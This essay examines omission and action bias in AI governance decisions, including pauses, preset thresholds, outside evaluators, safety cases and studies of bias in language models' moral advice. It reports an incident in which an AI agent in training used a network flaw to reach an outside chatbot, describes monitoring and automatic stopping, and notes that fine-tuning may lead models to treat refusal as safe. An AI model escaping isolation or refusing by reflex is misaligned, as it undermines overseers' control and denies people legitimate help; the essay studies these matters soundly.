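Amodei gives a more general reason for waiting. He thought in 2023 and 2024 that nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed laws risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the real threats. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests, hoping the results would help legislators write better rules later. But Amodei now thinks that the risks have arrived and that even governments' recent steps are at least a year behind.

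The delay is harder to defend given Burnham's warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. The talks might fail, and because the G20 presidency lasts until the end of 2027, a bill that waited for an agreement could easily arrive more than a year after that warning.

Waiting is useful only if the talks could change what the bill should contain. They could change some parts, such as the level of ability at which a model needs special safeguards. But the government already wants companies to disclose incidents and accept independent checks, and it could legislate for those first. A narrow bill alongside the talks would keep most of the benefit of waiting and lose less time.

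Omission bias would help explain the delay if ministers felt less responsible for an accident in an unregulated industry than for investment that a new law drove away. They may instead want the investment, or believe that Britain has more influence as a host than as a regulator. To test the official reason, ministers could imagine that Britain already had the law and ask whether they would suspend it until the talks ended. If they would keep it, the talks aren't a sufficient reason for going without one, although passing a law, unlike keeping one, takes parliamentary time.

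### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

The most common objection to a short pause in AI development is that it wouldn't stay short. Nobody knows how to prove a powerful model safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. If a government promised to lift a pause only after such proof, the pause could last for decades. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so the first models trained after a long one could be far more capable than the last models trained before it. Each extension would therefore make a government more afraid to end the pause.

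Critics of an AI pause often point to Germany. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium and took the country's oldest reactors offline. Those reactors never restarted. That summer, parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

The moratorium did lead to a permanent exit, but this required a new law, which parliament passed by a large majority. Germany had also planned to phase out nuclear power long before Fukushima, under a 2002 law. Merkel's coalition had postponed the phase-out only in the autumn of 2010, so the 2011 decision returned the country to roughly its earlier course. A three-month pause in a country with no such history might have ended on time.

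The German case shows that a pause can change politics while it lasts. With the oldest reactors already off, members of parliament could see that the country still had enough electricity, and someone would have had to defend a decision to restart them. A pause on AI could similarly let people get used to life without new models, and industries that fear competition from AI would have time to organise in favour of the pause.

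Other moratoriums ended. Biologists replaced their 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules within about two years, and the US government lifted its 2014 pause on funding certain risky virus research in 2017. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing. Critics also count it as one that became permanent, because a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, but that treaty was a new agreement. Bans on human cloning have lasted much longer. These cases can't show how often pauses persist, because they are few and people usually choose them to make a point.

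Competition would also make a permanent pause harder to sustain. Critics argue that a long pause would need worldwide enforcement, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause, but it also makes a pause less likely to continue just because nobody acted to end it.

How a pause ends depends heavily on what happens under the law if officials do nothing. If the pause continues until officials lift it, omission bias and status quo bias both favour keeping it. If it expires unless officials renew it, omission bias favours letting it end, while status quo bias may still favour renewal. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit is of the second kind, although it applies to particular models and not to a whole industry.

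An expiry date on a pause forces officials to give a reason for renewing it, but it can't stop a determined majority from doing so, and officials who fear blame might renew it every time. The condition for renewal matters as much as the date. "Nobody has proved the models safe" will be true at every renewal, but a company can fix a problem such as evaluators still having no access to its training runs.

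## Decision procedures and AI advice

An expiry date is one of several procedures that might make people less likely to passively accept a default or rush into a response. A company or government can also set thresholds before it sees a test result, record the harm from waiting as well as from acting, let outsiders inspect its work, or demand evidence of safety before the work continues. All of these can fail, and some may replace one bias with the other.

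### Thresholds and expiry dates

A threshold fixed in advance commits a company to a response before it knows the test result. The director of a training run might agree in January to halt if the model can write a working cyberattack. If the model writes one in March, everyone expects a halt, so norm theory predicts the director will feel less regret if the halt turns out badly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

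A threshold covers only the dangers its authors foresaw. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The rules also leave room for judgement, because someone has to decide when a risk is low enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when the pressure to relax them would be greatest.

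Repeating a test can also defeat a threshold. Suppose a company must halt if its model succeeds at 50 or more of 100 hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. The model would score below 50 about 13% of the time by luck. If staff can run the test five times and count any score below 50 as a pass, and the results are independent, the chance of avoiding a halt rises to about 50%. The company should therefore also fix the number of attempts in advance.

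A threshold can cause the opposite error if it is based only on the danger of continuing. In the earlier example, continuing carried a 4 in 100 risk of a serious incident, while halting carried about 5 in 100 because of a careless rival. A rule to halt whenever the risk of continuing exceeds 3 in 100 would force the director to make the riskier choice. Comparing both risks would be better in principle, but it requires an estimate of what the rival will do, and a director who wants to continue could easily exaggerate the danger from the rival.

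An expiry date keeps a halt from continuing just because nobody ends it, but it can also end the halt too soon. If the engineers hadn't finished their repairs after two weeks, the run would resume unless someone renewed the halt.

The company could require a signature for either choice, but it would still need a default in case nobody signs. A sensible default is whichever result is easier to undo. For a frontier training run, that is usually a longer halt, because idle chips only cost money. For an AI system that already helps diagnose patients, it might be a return to service.

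### Records and outside evaluators

Harm from acting is usually easier to see than harm from waiting. To correct for this, a director could write down the expected harm from both acting and waiting before each decision, and staff could later compare the estimate for the chosen option with what happened. They couldn't check the other estimate in the same way, because nobody sees the result of the option the director rejected.

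Inspecting both halted and continued runs afterwards would help. Suppose that missing a dangerous run is ten times as bad as halting a safe one. Then, as in the licensing example, a halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1/11, or about 9%. If engineers examine a random sample of the continued runs and find serious flaws in 15%, the company would have done better to halt them all. If they find serious flaws in only 3% of the halted runs, it would have done better to let all of those continue.

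Such records could show which way a company errs, but not why, since bonuses or poor information could produce the same pattern as bias. They are also much less useful for the worst dangers, because a careful company and a lucky one will both have a record of zero catastrophes.

Outside evaluators might notice choices that employees no longer think of as choices, such as leaving some runs unmonitored. They would need to see roughly what employees see, including alerts that didn't lead to a halt. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access.

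OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot gives them less access than Altman promised.

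Even with full access, evaluators who can only issue a warning don't change the default, which is that the run continues until someone at the company acts. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has more power, because it can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). This is evidence that a body with authority will sometimes use it, though not of whether two requests was the right number.

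Evaluators have a reason to recommend too many halts if people blame them for dangers they miss but not for needless delays, and too few if they depend on the company for future access.

### How a safety case reverses the default

A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where developers argue that a system is acceptably safe for a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to building AI models as well as releasing them.

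Like licensing, a safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. If the tests are inconclusive, the training run stops, whereas without this requirement it would continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes reviews that work partly in this way. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

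| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Sealed-off systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside the company | The model's alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

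Somebody already had to approve a release, so the review before it mainly raises the standard of evidence. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documents before training continues would be a bigger change. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and expects it to be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve. If nobody can write a rigorous case yet, a strict reviewer would have to block every training run, while a lenient one would accept weak arguments and change very little.

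OpenAI has gone further in reversing the default for emergencies. In the incident that led to its second pause, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network's settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work until 2.5 hours after that. If the 30-minute limit OpenAI had described in August applied to this alert, staff missed it by about two hours. They may have been unsure what they were looking at, so the delay doesn't prove omission bias.

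Under the November arrangements, software stops the work when it detects that a model has reached the internet. Models used in frontier research also stop producing output if the central control system breaks down. In both cases people now have to act to restart the work, whereas before they had to act to stop it.

Reversing the default doesn't make anyone's judgement more consistent. In the earlier example of 40 directors, requiring approval meant that fewer runs started, but 18 of them still changed their preferred outcome when the default changed. Under a safety case rule, directors with omission bias would hold back some runs that were worth doing, much as critics say the FDA holds back good drugs. The rule could still be an improvement if a dangerous run is much worse than a needless halt.

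The rule could also encourage action bias. At a company where building is normal, staff who have spent weeks writing a safety case will expect the director to approve it, and refusing may feel like the abnormal choice. A director who approves it for that reason, when stopping would be at least as good, has replaced omission bias with action bias. Staff may also assume the run is safe and collect only the evidence that supports that conclusion. One safeguard is to have someone outside the team write the case against continuing, with as much time and data as the team had.

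### Whether these procedures work on people

There is little experimental evidence that any of these procedures reduces omission bias or action bias in people. The experiments described earlier tested some of the conditions that the procedures would create, but they did not test preset thresholds, expiry dates or safety cases.

Requiring a signature for either option would prevent people from choosing by doing nothing, but it might not make them neutral. Ritov and Baron's subjects still leaned towards the status quo when both options required an action. A signature might also make others judge the choice more harshly, as third players did in the money game when takers had to click, but that result doesn't show that signatures would lead to better choices.

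The evidence on accountability gives reason to doubt that outside evaluators will solve the problem. Accountability barely changed politicians' preference for the status quo, and it strengthened that preference in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment.

The case for these procedures therefore depends mostly on reasoning about defaults and incentives. That may be enough to justify a simple procedure, such as writing down both risks. But a rule that could delay every frontier model should be tested first, for example with the lottery on small runs described earlier.

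### Omission bias in language models

The director could also ask an AI model for advice. A model has no bonus to protect, and it can answer the same question in two separate conversations without remembering its first answer, which a person can't do. But models learn from human writing and then from further training, and either could bias them. Their advice can also influence users' own judgements, as ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice did in research by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl that Lee and colleagues cite.

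In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder published four studies of how language models handle moral decisions. The first compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

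The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also varied the wording of the questions. Because most of the models leaned towards "no", their advice could flip when a question was reworded. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, so the models' behaviour wasn't limited to the artificial stories that philosophers use.

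In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause of both biases. They compared models with and without *fine-tuning*, the further training that makes a text-predicting model behave like a helpful chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and they then treat "no" as the safe answer elsewhere. If fine-tuning is the cause, developers may be able to correct the biases by changing it. Few companies publish a model both with and without fine-tuning, so it is hard to check whether the finding holds for chatbots in general.

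Lee and colleagues tested models on a larger set of dilemmas, called OMIT. They started with 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas and used a language model to rewrite each one in two versions with opposite defaults. They told it that the person about to act must never be the decision-maker's superior, because the tested models might then say "no" out of obedience. They then had a model answer from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two viewpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

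The table gives the results of the paired-frame test. The first eight models are from the main experiment, and the last five are from an additional one.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
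| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the original eight models, but it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B because it so often chose to intervene in both versions. Its omission bias rate minus its action bias rate was about −16 percentage points, so making an outcome the default made Gemini about 16 points less likely to choose it. A company that picked Gemini for its low omission bias would get an adviser that leans towards intervening.

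These rates overstate how often the models would show omission bias on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose cases likely to expose it. The eight models averaged 30% on the chosen dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones. Some of the measured omission bias could also be the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models were more biased than humans.

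Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. A model this sensitive to labels could give a director different advice for reasons unrelated to action or inaction.

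All 13 models are well behind the current frontier. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias, which suggests that newer models might do better. But Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because models also differ in how developers train them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much higher rate of omission bias than the older GPT-4o, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee less bias. The dilemmas weren't about AI policy, so the rates are weak evidence of how any model would answer a director's question about a training run.

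### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

In the main experiment, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. Lee and colleagues then tried four other ways of asking. The table gives the averages for the original eight models.

| Instructions to the model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
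| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning can help, as in a case where a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B had to answer immediately, it chose not to report the colleague in one version of the case and not to withdraw a pending report in the other. When it could reason first, it treated the patients' need for the medicine as most important in both versions, so it declined to report the colleague in the first and withdrew the report in the second.

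Reasoning didn't always improve the answers. Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs of answers that had shown omission bias. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 still showed omission bias and 73 switched to action bias. Some answers that had been consistent also became biased towards action. Llama 3.1 70B's overall consistency fell from 84.4% to 74.8%, even though its omission bias fell slightly.

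The average for stating a principle obscures one very bad result, from Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose from 49% to 90%. Across the other seven models, the average fell from about 27% to 11%, about as low as with step-by-step reasoning. A company should test the model it plans to use, because a method that works well for most models can fail badly for a particular one.

Asking the models to imagine the opposite default was the worst method, although it resembles the paired-frame test. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model first gives a quick answer, which is often inaction, and then uses its later reasoning to justify it. Arguing for the opposite may have failed for the same reason. These results don't undermine the paired-frame test, in which each version gets a separate answer, or show that the same exercises would fail with people.

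Warnings about bias can backfire too. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models with prompts meant to reduce biases. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to favour whichever option came first. But they made the models slightly less accurate on a group of judgement biases that includes status quo bias and reluctance to abandon a failing investment.

Huang and colleagues had more success with *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside a model while it produces an answer. It reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. But when they used it against judgement biases, one model's scores on tests of its other abilities fell by up to 19 percentage points, so the correction could make its advice worse in other ways.

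Consistent advice can still be bad. A model that recommends the run whether or not going ahead is the default may estimate the danger poorly or give too much weight to the benefits. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects more broadly that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so anyone who removes a bias from a model has to decide which shortcuts to keep. For omission bias, that includes deciding whether a reluctance to cause harm is an error or a sound moral rule.

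A director who wants advice from a model should ask about both defaults in separate conversations, let it reason before it answers, and repeat the questions with different wording. If the recommended outcome changes, the director should disregard the recommendation, though the model's list of risks may still be useful. A company's own model is also a poor independent adviser on whether that company should halt, because the company decided how to train it.
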